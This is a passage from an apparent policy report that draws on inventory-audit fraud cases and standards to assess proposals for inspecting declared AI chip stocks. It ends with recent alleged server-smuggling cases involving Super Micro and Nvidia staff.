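| Fake goods | Salad oil, MiniScribe, the ZZZZ Best building | Only with a better test of each item | Samples from the full depth of a tank, opened boxes, a call to the building's owner |
| Moved or borrowed goods | Crazy Eddie, Laribee Wire | Usually not | Counts at all sites together, recorded identities, and delivery and ownership records |
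| Predictable sample | Phar-Mor | Yes, if kept secret, and even four stores might have been enough | A fixed record for every store before the choice of stores |
| Altered papers | Crazy Eddie, MiniScribe | No, if the company could alter the new results too | Copies outside the company's control |
| Compromised third party | Salad oil, ZZZZ Best | No | A source with its own knowledge and no tie to the company |

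Phar-Mor is the clearest case for random sampling, though keeping the sample secret mattered far more there than its size. When a company borrows goods to pass a count, checking more items in one shop would only find more borrowed televisions, but visiting every shop on the same day would prevent the company from showing one shipment several times. Same-day visits would still not expose goods borrowed from a supplier and kept in one place until the count was over.

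A larger sample can do harm if the third party is compromised. As with the forged letters at McKesson, 200 matching replies from a custodian who copies the borrower's records are no better evidence than 20, but they may make the auditor more confident.

These differences affect how an inspector should spend limited time at a data center. A modest sample can detect widespread false entries once the inspector has the operator's full list and has chosen the racks in secret. Much of the remaining time is better spent powering up the selected machines, checking their identities, and comparing the list with records that the operator did not write.

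## Inventory audits since 2002: fraud rules, remote counts and measured accuracy

Auditors missed MiniScribe's bricks and Phar-Mor's false store inventories. Their routine work was better suited to catching mistakes than deception. American auditors now also follow a separate standard on fraud. The AICPA's Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99 (SAS 99) took effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002. For listed companies, its amended text is now PCAOB's *AS 2401*, and the international equivalent is ISA 240.

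### What the fraud standards ask auditors to do

AS 2401 distinguishes fraud from error by intent. Typing 500 instead of 50 is an error if a clerk does it by accident and fraud if a manager does it to raise profit. The account is wrong by the same amount either way, but only the manager is likely to alter the shipping papers to match, so the PCAOB warns that procedures that work well against error may not work against fraud.

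The left column below lists steps the standard suggests when an auditor has identified a risk of fraud in stock quantities. The other columns apply each step to the tricks described earlier.

| Step in AS 2401 | Trick it obstructs | What could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Observe stock on unexpected dates or at unexpected sites | Preparing only the sites the auditor will visit | Convincing fakes that stay in place all year |
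| Have the company count every site on the same date | Moving goods from one count to the next | Goods borrowed from an outsider for the day |
| Examine boxed goods and the way goods are stacked | Bricks in cartons, hollow stacks | Fakes that look right with the box open |
| Sort the count by serial number | Listing one item twice | One item shown under two labels |
| Keep copies of count sheets and tags | Changing figures after the count | False figures called out during the count |

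Most of these steps predate SAS 99. The standard it replaced, SAS 82 of 1997, reproduced in PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*, already suggested unannounced visits, same-day counts, opening boxes and looking for hollow squares. AS 2401 also mentions unexpected dates, not just unexpected sites, and suggests the sort by serial number. It uses laptop computers as its example of stock that thieves can easily move and sell, where the 1997 text used jewelry.

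The more important change in 2002 was that SAS 99 required auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable in every audit. Under SAS 82, changing the audit approach from year to year had been one of several possible responses to a suspected fraud. The steps in the table remained examples, however, and an auditor who identifies no particular fraud risk in inventory may use none of them.

An auditor looks for that risk by considering whether people at the company have an incentive to commit fraud, an opportunity and a way to justify it to themselves. SAS 82 cautioned that nobody could easily rank such warning signs or combine them into a model that predicts fraud well. The auditor is also supposed to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. A chip inspector can skip much of this assessment, because an operator that could profit from diverting chips and keeps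 the records has an incentive and an opportunity. The steps in the table should therefore be the inspector's normal practice.

A company's staff have to know the date of a stock count because they do the counting, but the auditor can still refuse to say which sites auditors will attend. Phar-Mor's managers exploited advance knowledge of those sites. A data center inspector who only needs to find listed machines doesn't depend on a company-wide count and can arrive unannounced on any day.

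Suppose an operator lends a batch of servers to a barred company for 73 days of the year, or a fifth of the time. If the inspector makes four visits on independently chosen random days without notice, the chance of arriving at least once while the servers are away is

1 − 0.8^4 = 59 percent

With ten visits it is 89 percent. These figures assume that the inspector looks for those servers on every visit and that the operator can't bring them back while the inspector waits at the gate.

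Even with these steps, auditors following AS 2401 are poorly equipped to detect forged documents. The PCAOB acknowledges that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained as experts in doing so. Collusion can also mislead an auditor who has done everything properly, for example when an outsider involved in the fraud confirms a false balance. McKesson's forged supplier letters could therefore still deceive an auditor today. An inspector who relies on purchase invoices or shipping papers should get copies directly from the manufacturer or carrier.

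Under SAS 82, the significance of a deliberate misstatement too small to matter in the accounts depended on who made it. A junior employee's theft from petty cash is little evidence of fraud elsewhere in the books, but a small falsification by a senior manager may mean that the problem is widespread. The auditor then had to reconsider how much to test and whether to trust the company's controls. A chip inspector could likewise check the whole site after finding one forged label that a site manager ordered, whereas ten mistyped serial numbers may only need correcting.

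The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published a revised ISA 240 in July 2025. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 and includes a new section on what auditors must do once they find or suspect fraud (IAASB, 2025). According to a comparison by the website Ciferi, a secondary source, auditors are expected under the revised text to vary the nature and timing of their procedures as well as the size of their samples. The distinction is sound, because a company that knows the auditor never opens cartons won't be surprised if the sample grows from 40 to 60.

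The AICPA has also finished a new fraud standard, SAS 151, for American audits that the PCAOB does not regulate. It takes effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026).

### Comparing lists held by different parties

Sorting a company's count by serial number reveals a duplicated item only if both entries are on the same list. A borrower can exploit this by offering the same goods as security to two lenders, a practice known as double pledging.

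Suppose an operator owns 1,000 servers. It borrows from one bank against servers 1 to 600 and from another against servers 401 to 1,000. Each bank sends an inspector, who finds all 600 servers on that bank's list, switched on and correctly labelled. Together the banks think they have 1,200 servers as security, but servers 401 to 600 are on both lists. If the operator stops paying, both banks will claim those 200 servers.

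Neither bank could discover the double pledging by drawing a larger sample or opening more cases, because the operator's only false claim is that no one else has a right to the same machines. An auditor can look for double pledging by confirming the details of pledged warehouse receipts with lenders, one of the steps in AS 2510, but only with lenders it knows about. The banks could find it with certainty by comparing their lists.

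Chip registers could have the same weakness. The owner of a group of accelerators and the company renting them might both declare them, or an operator might declare one batch to two governments. If one regulator holds all the lists, sorting by serial number will reveal the duplicates. Regulators with separate registers have to exchange serial numbers, and those numbers have to identify the same kind of unit. If one register lists server cases and another lists the accelerators inside them, a search for matches will find none even when the hardware is the same.

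An operator may have legitimate reasons to declare the same chips twice, so a match only shows that the regulators need to ask about them. The regulators also have to agree whose declaration counts before adding the lists together, or they will overstate the total.

### How often auditors' inventory work falls short

The PCAOB inspects audit firms by reviewing parts of selected audits, and its reports give some indication of how well auditors do this work. Its 2022 inspections covered about 157 firms and parts of 710 audits, according to the consulting firm Protiviti (2023). The PCAOB reported that 40 percent of the audits it reviewed that year had deficiencies, which concern whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion and are distinct from other breaches of PCAOB rules. The share was 29 percent in 2020, according to CFO Dive.

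CFO Dive lists inventory among the most common problem areas in the 2021 inspections, along with revenue, expected credit losses and equity. Those inspections covered 558 American companies and 132 from other countries. CPA Practice Advisor's *Accounting Firms Are Messing Up on Audits at an Unacceptable Rate* reports that inventory was again among the most common in 2022. The 40 percent figure covers all areas, so it can't be used as a failure rate for inventory work.

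The 40 percent figure also should not be applied to American audits generally. The PCAOB selects many of the audits it inspects because it considers them risky, and it looks most closely at the difficult parts. The rise since 2020 may partly reflect changes in what the inspectors chose to examine.

A deficiency means that the auditor did too little work to support the opinion, though the client's inventory may still have been correct. An auditor can also follow every required step and be deceived by a well-prepared fake. The inspections therefore measure whether auditors did the work that the standards require, and are little evidence of how often that work would expose a fraud.

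A government that sets up chip inspections could collect better evidence by having a cooperative operator remove a few servers, substitute some dummies and alter some labels without telling the inspectors, then recording how many of these faults they find. If they find 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate for faults of that kind is about 60 percent, although with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. The test would also give the inspectorate an estimate of non-sampling risk. The result would apply only to the tricks the testers had thought of.

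### Who discovers frauds

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2024* covered 1,921 cases. Tips first exposed 43 percent of them, and external auditors 3 percent.

The 3 percent alone can't show that audits are bad at finding fraud, although people often cite it as evidence. The survey includes only discovered frauds, which are not a random sample of all frauds. It also doesn't show how many of them the auditors had an opportunity to find. If an employee reports a fraud in March, for example, the year-end audit comes too late to discover it.

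Suppose auditors found three of the 100 discovered frauds in a survey. If tips and other means exposed the other 97 before the auditors arrived, and there were no other frauds, the auditors caught every fraud that remained. If another 200 frauds went through an audit and are still undiscovered, the auditors caught at most 3 of 203. The survey result would be 3 percent in both cases.

Most of the surveyed cases were also thefts by employees, often too small to cause the material misstatements that external auditors look for. And the survey cannot include frauds that managers never attempted because they expected somebody to check the stock.

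The figure for tips is more directly useful to a chip inspector. Insiders can report things that no test of a declared list would reveal, such as a building the operator left off it. Hidden chips need people to install, power and repair them, and any of those people might report them. An inspectorate would want a safe way for employees to do so, along with rewards or legal protection. It would also have to check what they report. AS 2401 cautions that a person who alleges fraud may be mistaken or have motives the auditor doesn't know about.

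### How accurate honest records are

An inspector who finds a discrepancy also needs to know how often honest record-keepers make mistakes. The best-known field study, DeHoratius and Raman's *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), compared nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer with physical counts and found that 65 percent of the records were wrong.

This result depends on what counts as a wrong record. Each record gave the quantity of one product in one store, and it counted as inaccurate if it differed at all from the quantity on the shelf. The invented example below shows how much the choice of measure matters.

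| Product | Quantity in the record | Quantity on the shelf | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| B | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Two of the three records are wrong, an error rate of 67 percent. Ignoring sign, the differences add up to two units out of 40, or 5 percent. They cancel out, so the store's total is exactly right. Someone reordering product A needs that product's record to be correct, while an auditor mainly cares about the total value of the stock.

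A chip inspector should report missing machines and unlisted machines separately, because they would cancel out in a total, as servers 105 and 106 did in the five-server example.

The retail figure does not give an expected error rate for data centers. Shops sell many cheap, interchangeable goods, and a cashier who scans one flavor of yogurt twice instead of scanning two different flavors makes the stock records for both wrong. Servers are expensive, stay in their racks for a long time and are individually numbered, so their records should be more accurate. GAO's estimate of about 24 percent for Air Force equipment at the Florida site is a reason not to assume this. The stores belonged to a single retailer and the Air Force equipment was at a few sites, so neither result is representative of its industry.

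A dishonest operator caught with eight missing servers can blame careless record-keeping, and the inspector has to judge whether that is plausible. The pattern of errors can help. Suppose a full count of a hall, checked in both directions, finds eight discrepancies. If honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to leave a server missing or unlisted, the chance that all eight would be missing servers would be 1 in 256.

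But honest mistakes can also fall mostly in one direction, as at the Florida site, where the contractor had already returned every item that GAO's staff could not find. If a data center's staff log new servers carefully but often forget to log removals, nearly all their errors will be machines that are listed but missing. The inspector should ask where each one went and confirm the answer with whoever received it. A scrap dealer's own records and the remains of a server are much better evidence than a form the operator filled in afterwards.

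### Counts by video, drone and radio tag

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, auditors could not travel to many of the stock counts they had planned to attend. According to *The New Working World of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), the accounting firm KPMG offered its staff several alternatives in March 2020, including attending counts by video call.

In a typical remote count, one of the client's employees walks through the warehouse with a phone or camera while the auditor watches from elsewhere. The auditor chooses items from the inventory list, asks the employee to find them, and reads the labels on the screen. For the floor-to-book test, the auditor asks the employee to stop at a shelf, then looks up the goods on that shelf in the list. The auditor can therefore test in both directions, but the client decides where the camera points and which building the employee stands in.

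An auditor can reduce this advantage by asking for one continuous recording from the street entrance, changing the route without warning, and having the employee open boxes that the auditor picks during the call. These requests make it harder to use old footage or a prepared corner of the warehouse. The auditor still can't see what is happening off camera, where someone could be moving goods to the next aisle. Video inspections of data centers, discussed in a later section, have the same weakness.

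There is little evidence on how well remote counts work. In 2022, PCAOB staff spoke to more than 200 audit committee chairs, the board members who oversee a company's audit, about their 2021 audits. According to CAQ's summary (2023), remote work seemed more effective in lower-risk areas, such as checking cash against documents, than for observing inventory, and it needed closer supervision. These are impressions from people who hire auditors, and nobody had tested remote and in-person counts against stock with known errors. The chairs' view is still plausible, because a bank can confirm a cash balance directly, whereas a remote auditor can see the warehouse only through the client's camera.

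Companies have also begun to count stock with drones and radio tags. A drone can photograph labels on high shelves. In radio-frequency identification (RFID), each item carries a tag that sends back a stored number when a reader transmits to it. The simplest tags need no battery because they draw power from the reader's signal. A reader can identify many tags in seconds without a clear view of them, and software can compare the results with the book record.

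These tools can remove sampling risk by making it practical to check every item, but they do little to detect the kinds of fakes used in the earlier cases. A drone would have photographed the correct labels on MiniScribe's cartons but not the bricks inside. An RFID reader detects the tag rather than the server, so an operator could peel off the tag, leave it on the shelf and ship the server abroad. Metal also interferes with radio signals, so tags are less reliable among server racks. Attestation avoids the problem of removable tags because the key is inside the accelerator.

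If the operator supplies the RFID reader and software, their output could be a copy of the book record. Inspectors should bring their own readers, or at least hide some test tags in the hall and check whether the operator's system reports them.

### The stalled revision of AS 2510

American standards for listed companies offer little guidance on these methods. Under PCAOB standard AS 2510, the auditor ordinarily has to "be present at the time of count" when a company relies solely on a physical count. The standard doesn't address whether watching a live video counts as being present. The PCAOB adopted it in 2003 as an interim standard, using the AICPA's existing wording, and has described its requirements as "some of the oldest" among its current standards.

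The board began work on a revision and then stopped. In November 2023, its chair announced that the board had added inventory to its medium-term agenda (PCAOB, 2023). A year later the project had moved to the short-term agenda, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Here's What's On the Updated PCAOB Standard-Setting, Rulemaking Agendas* (2024) reported that the board expected to publish a proposal in 2025.

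According to Rehmann's *PCAOB pushes for modernized auditing standards for inventory* (2025), the staff were considering whether drones, RFID and real-time tracking should supplement an auditor's visit or replace it. They were also considering what auditors should do when an outside warehouse holds the stock or an outside firm counts it, and how far to adjust the work to the kind of inventory. All of these questions would matter to a chip inspector, especially the first, because an inspector can compare an automated system's data with the chips on site only if visits continue.

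In December 2025 the project page still described the staff as developing a proposal. The PCAOB then came under new leadership, which dropped nearly all the pending projects on 5 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law (*US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026). The interim agenda had three items: quality control at audit firms, inspections of broker-dealer audits, and research on data and technology (Ho, *PCAOB to Seek Public Input on Standard-Setting Agenda for First Time*, 2026).

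In June the board asked the public which projects it should take up. The candidates described in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (Ho, 2026) included fraud but not inventory. By late November 2026 the agenda in PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* included a project to amend AS 2401 but none to revise AS 2510. The staff were still preparing a plan for the AS 2401 project. The board left open the possibility of amending more of its interim standards later. Its technology research could eventually lead to guidance on drones or tags, but the agenda does not commit the board to producing any.

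## Proposals for inspecting declared AI chips, 2023 to 2025

Five proposals published between 2023 and 2025 describe how an inspector might check a declared stock of AI chips. None reports a trial. Their claims about what an inspector would detect are based on calculation and on experience with other inspections, mainly of nuclear material and missiles.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for detecting forbidden training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether methods from nuclear treaties could verify a country's list of chips, and described a scheme, explicitly not as a policy suggestion. Wasil and colleagues (2024) surveyed ten verification methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI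 Development*, rated how feasible such methods are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed legal text, a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt the development of AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

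The proposals mostly borrow from arms control, where inspectors also compare a declared list with what they find. Shavit mentions financial audits and argues that, as in an audit, refusing an inspection would be a sign of guilt. Auditors usually draw a weaker conclusion from a refusal, and may withhold a clean opinion without accusing the client of fraud. Scher and Thiergart also mention inventory audits, but only for chip factories.

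### Finding the chips on the list

In Shavit's design, the inspector picks chips at random from a directory of who owns which chip, and the operator has to produce them. The inspector first checks that each chip's serial number matches the one requested. This is a book-to-floor test, and it shows that the operator still has the chip and has not secretly resold it. The inspector then reads a log of what the chip has been computing and looks for signs of tampering.

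Baker includes the same test, calling it "diversion detection inspections." An operator who can't produce a chip could say that it had just gone to another site, so Baker suggests requiring data centers and storage sites to keep each chip for some minimum period. Enough of the listed chips would then be there to inspect.

The draft treaty goes further and would require an operator's government to give 14 days' notice before chips are moved, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, so an operator could not explain a missing chip by producing its own scrap record.

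All five proposals rely on identifiers, but their assumptions about them differ. Shavit assumes a number burned into the chip that an inspector can read both physically and electronically. Baker would make a unique identifier a treaty obligation, and Wasil and colleagues say governments could require one. Scher and Thiergart assume inspectors can use identifiers. The draft treaty calls for serial numbers only "where available". Inspectors would have the same trouble with unnumbered chips that GAO's staff had with unnumbered Air Force equipment.

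Shavit also explains why an inspector should not rely on attestation alone. An operator has unlimited physical access to its own chips and, with enough skill, can defeat their security features. Most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide from someone who later examines the chip. An inspector could therefore check every chip electronically and physically examine a random sample.

Shavit suggests that an operator worried about secrets could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site for physical examination, rather than have them examined in the data center. Either way, the operator loses some computing time. Baker's cost estimate assumes that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day.

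Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of checking the identity and number of chips as "high" and expect it to take less than a year to prepare. They give the same rating to a system in which chips prove their location remotely, but expect that to take two to four years. These are rough estimates of what is technically possible if governments grant access, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be politically difficult. The estimates don't measure how often the checks would succeed, and an inspector who is ready to count servers within a year could still mistake a dummy for a real one.

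### How many chips to check

Only Shavit and Baker calculate a sample size. Both use the detection formula that gives an auditor 59 draws, but they aim for a 90 percent chance of detection. Matching the auditor's 95 percent would require about 30 percent more draws.

Shavit's calculation starts from the number of chips a forbidden training run would need. A run the size of the one that produced PaLM, a large Google language model, would occupy about 82 H100s (Nvidia accelerators) for a year, or 0.08 percent of a stock of 100,000 chips. Each chip would save a snapshot of its memory at random times, once every ten days on average, so a chip used throughout a month has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one incriminating snapshot. The inspector then needs just under 3,000 draws over the year, or about 245 a month.

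The size of the run matters much more than how many chips the operator spreads it across. Using fewer chips for longer gains the operator little, because repeated inspections give the inspector more chances to pick each chip.

| Training run to detect | Draws a year from 1,000 chips | From 100,000 chips | From 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
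| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected run about four times larger than PaLM | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |

The number of chips to sample grows almost in proportion to the number the operator owns, because the run needs a fixed number of chips. An audit sample grows in the same way when auditors look for a fixed number of false entries in a longer record.

Shavit designed these samples to catch training runs, but the serial-number check would also find missing chips. If 82 of the 100,000 chips were missing all year, 2,980 draws would have a 91 percent chance of hitting at least one. If only one were missing, the chance would be 3 percent, so the sample suits a limit on large training runs but not a strict export rule. The 2026 proposals for export inspections, covered in the next section, address that problem more directly.

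Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit treated all the world's chips as one stock because several operators could each lend a few chips to a forbidden run, keeping the share at each one small.

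Baker assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, hidden among 2.5 billion. That total was far larger than the number of chips in existence, and Baker chose it to show that the cost of inspection would stay manageable even after enormous growth. Under these assumptions, an inspectorate would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. Baker warns that these figures are extremely rough approximations.

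Neither calculation allows for non-sampling risk, so inspectors who sometimes failed to recognise a bad chip would need more draws than these.

### Finding chips that are not on the list

A random draw from the directory can't select an unlisted chip. Baker gives the fullest account of how to look for unlisted chips inside a declared data center, and considers several places an operator might put them.

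An operator could leave unlisted chips in plain sight among the declared servers. To find these, Baker's inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms and look up the identifiers of selected ones, which is a floor-to-book test. They would search areas that supposedly contain no chips, both by eye and with chip-detecting equipment, and compare the building with its declared plans to find secret rooms. An operator could also move chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, as companies have moved stock between warehouses during a count. Baker would post inspectors at the exits to check whatever leaves a room they have not yet visited.

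Wasil and colleagues suggest matching chip identifiers to the declared inventory. This would test both existence and completeness in a building if inspectors catalogued every chip there. Wasil and colleagues recognise that an operator might conceal hardware or falsify a chip's activity log. They suggest two stronger forms of access, permanent on-site inspectors and short-notice inspections when somebody suspects a violation.

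Scher and Thiergart combine a count with a random sample of the expected chips. The count can detect a surplus or a shortage, but not a swap like that of servers 105 and 106. To protect against hidden chips, they rely mainly on tracking each chip from the factory onwards.

Shavit relies on the same idea. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips. If monitors record every chip those factories make and every later change of owner, their directory of chips doesn't depend on what the operator declares. Whoever last held a missing chip has to account for it. In audit terms, this is evidence from the supplier, which an auditor needs when a client may have left something out.

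This kind of inspection works only for chips that somebody has tracked from the start. Shavit noted that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might never locate. By the time Scher and Thiergart wrote, manufacturers had sold millions.

Scher and colleagues want governments to find these existing chips and gather them into declared facilities. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity use, interviews with data center technicians and reports from insiders. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100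 chips could be quite difficult to find.

The history of nuclear inspection supports their emphasis on outside evidence. Baker reports that the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The agency has investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities in four countries. It began investigating in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the agency's ordinary procedures were the main reason it began investigating such a site.

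Baker still tentatively considers the proposed chip scheme highly reliable because a cheat would have to get past at least five separate checks. The number of checks is encouraging if they fail independently, but several depend on access to sites that the operator's government controls. A government that is itself cheating could obstruct all of those checks at once.

### How much error to accept

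Baker's figure of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, the number a country would need for a serious violation, corresponds to an auditor's tolerable misstatement. Baker also points out that the allowances for different violations must not add up to more than the overall limit. If that limit is 10,000 chips, an inspector can't accept nearly 10,000 hidden chips and also nearly 10,000 tampered-with ones.

The draft treaty instead exempts small groups of chips. Its duties apply to any "covered chip cluster", a group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to register the location, type and quantity of the chips in these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

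Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips partly by calculating what that many could do if hidden. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, above which the treaty would require a training run to be approved and monitored. They would take two years to perform 10^24, above which the treaty would ban the run. This is a sensible way to set a threshold because it starts from the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

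However, the limit applies to each cluster, not to the total, so a thousand separate groups of 16 chips would contain 16,000 chips without any group having to appear on the register. The draft prohibits connecting such groups or rotating them between sites to avoid monitoring, but an inspector could not enforce this just by counting chips.

Shavit's and Baker's formulas give the number of chips an inspector must sample to find at least one bad chip. One may be enough to establish a violation if its log shows a forbidden training run. But a missing chip might be a clerical error, and the formulas don't help an inspector decide how many such errors to forgive.

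| Proposal | Existence | Completeness | Serial numbers | Sample size | Error tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Yes, by random sample | Indirectly, by tracking chips from the factory | Burned into the chip | Formula, for 90% detection | Set by the size of training run to detect |
| Baker | Yes, by random sample | Yes, by searches at declared sites and intelligence elsewhere | Required by treaty | 58,000 to 580,000 a year worldwide | 10,000 to 100,000 chips, as an assumption |
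| Wasil and colleagues | Yes, by matching identifiers | At the inspected site, if inspectors catalogue everything | Could be required | None | None |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes, by random sample | Partly, by a count and by tracking chips from the factory | Assumed | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, by inventory verification | Yes, by searches for existing chips | "Where available" | None | Groups of up to 16 H100s exempt, with no limit on the total |

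### The inventory reports that US rules already require

One part of these schemes already exists in American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, created a category called the Data Center Validated End User in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). It lets approved data centers in certain countries receive controlled chips more quickly and predictably. Only data centers that the agency has named in the regulations qualify. As of August 2026, the regulations still included the guidelines for approving them, in the agency's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

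An approved data center must report to the agency twice a year. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the report must include a "record of current inventory of eligible items received", with the dates and the names of those who received them. Companies that re-export chips to these data centers from another country must also report twice a year, giving the quantity and value of what they sent, the recipient's name and address, and any intermediaries.

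The inventory report serves as the book record, and the operator commits to it before learning which items the inspector will ask to see, so the operator has less room to adjust the list than Phar-Mor's managers had. If the list includes serial numbers, the inspector can draw a random sample from it for a book-to-floor test. If it gives only quantities, the inspector can check the total but not whether the chips are the ones the operator reported.

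The inspector can also compare reports from different parties and different dates. Suppose an operator reports 4,000 accelerators at a data center in January and 4,700 in July, while suppliers report sending 1,000 there in between. The operator then has to explain what happened to the other 300. This comparison requires no visit, and the suppliers' figures don't come from the operator.

But a consistent set of reports doesn't show that the chips are there. An operator that had passed 300 accelerators to a barred company could keep them on the list and report 5,000. It could also lend them out in February and have them back by July, leaving both reports accurate. The record also covers only eligible items that the data center has received, so it isn't a full list of the accelerators in the building. To find a chip bought through another channel, an inspector would have to start with the chips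 in the racks and look for them in the record.

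## Staged servers in chip inspections, 2025 and 2026

None of the five proposals included a trial, but by 2025 people were already inspecting exported AI servers. Manufacturers audited some of their customers, and the US Commerce Department made post-shipment verifications, which are visits to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. US prosecutors allege that in 2025 one group of smugglers prepared replica servers for both kinds of inspection. Each visit was a book-to-floor test, because the inspectors had come to see servers that the buyer was supposed to have.

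### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with the company, which is not a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

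The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that between 2024 and 2025 a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors say the servers often went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. They say at least $510 million of servers went to China this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They gave no total for the servers Company-1 sent on.

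Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and weaken the audits. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, and helping to produce false leases that made it seem Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases.

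In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team saw non-working replicas. One auditor was allegedly away at the time, staying with a buyer, and would have had to rely on other people's reports or photographs.

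The Commerce Department arranged its own visit for December. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas the day before, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered a Commerce officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection. Whether the officer was deceived is not public.

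So far only Sun has admitted guilt. The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that in October 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. In March, prosecutors had charged him with only the first three. His plea establishes his guilt on those counts and makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did, or every detail of the indictment.

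Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027, but EconoTimes later reported that he is due in court on 3 May. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to, so a trial may reveal much more about how the inspections went.

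Super Micro says the three men deceived it too, and that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. In November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating the company and complained of limited cooperation, a complaint Super Micro disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

### A site inspection in Taiwan

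A second case centred on an inspection that took place before the servers were at the site. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted a senior Nvidia manager, two senior Super Micro employees and several others over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 accelerators. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Taiwan has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

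Both manufacturers had rules against resale. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, which draws on the prosecutors' press release, a buyer had to get onto Nvidia's list of approved customers, declare who would use the servers and for what, and agree not to resell them. An order for eight or more servers also required a site visit.

The buyer was a Taiwanese server trader, Flying Tiger, which said it would install the machines in space rented from Chief Telecom, a colocation company. Staff from Nvidia and Super Micro inspected the space on 10 September 2025. According to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger passed off a price quotation as a lease. They also allege that the Nvidia manager knew the space could not house 130 such servers, hid this from Nvidia's reviewers, and pressed for approval before they had finished their review.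 Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing the trade newspaper Digitimes, says the inspectors found a working site that lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for the order, and that nobody objected.

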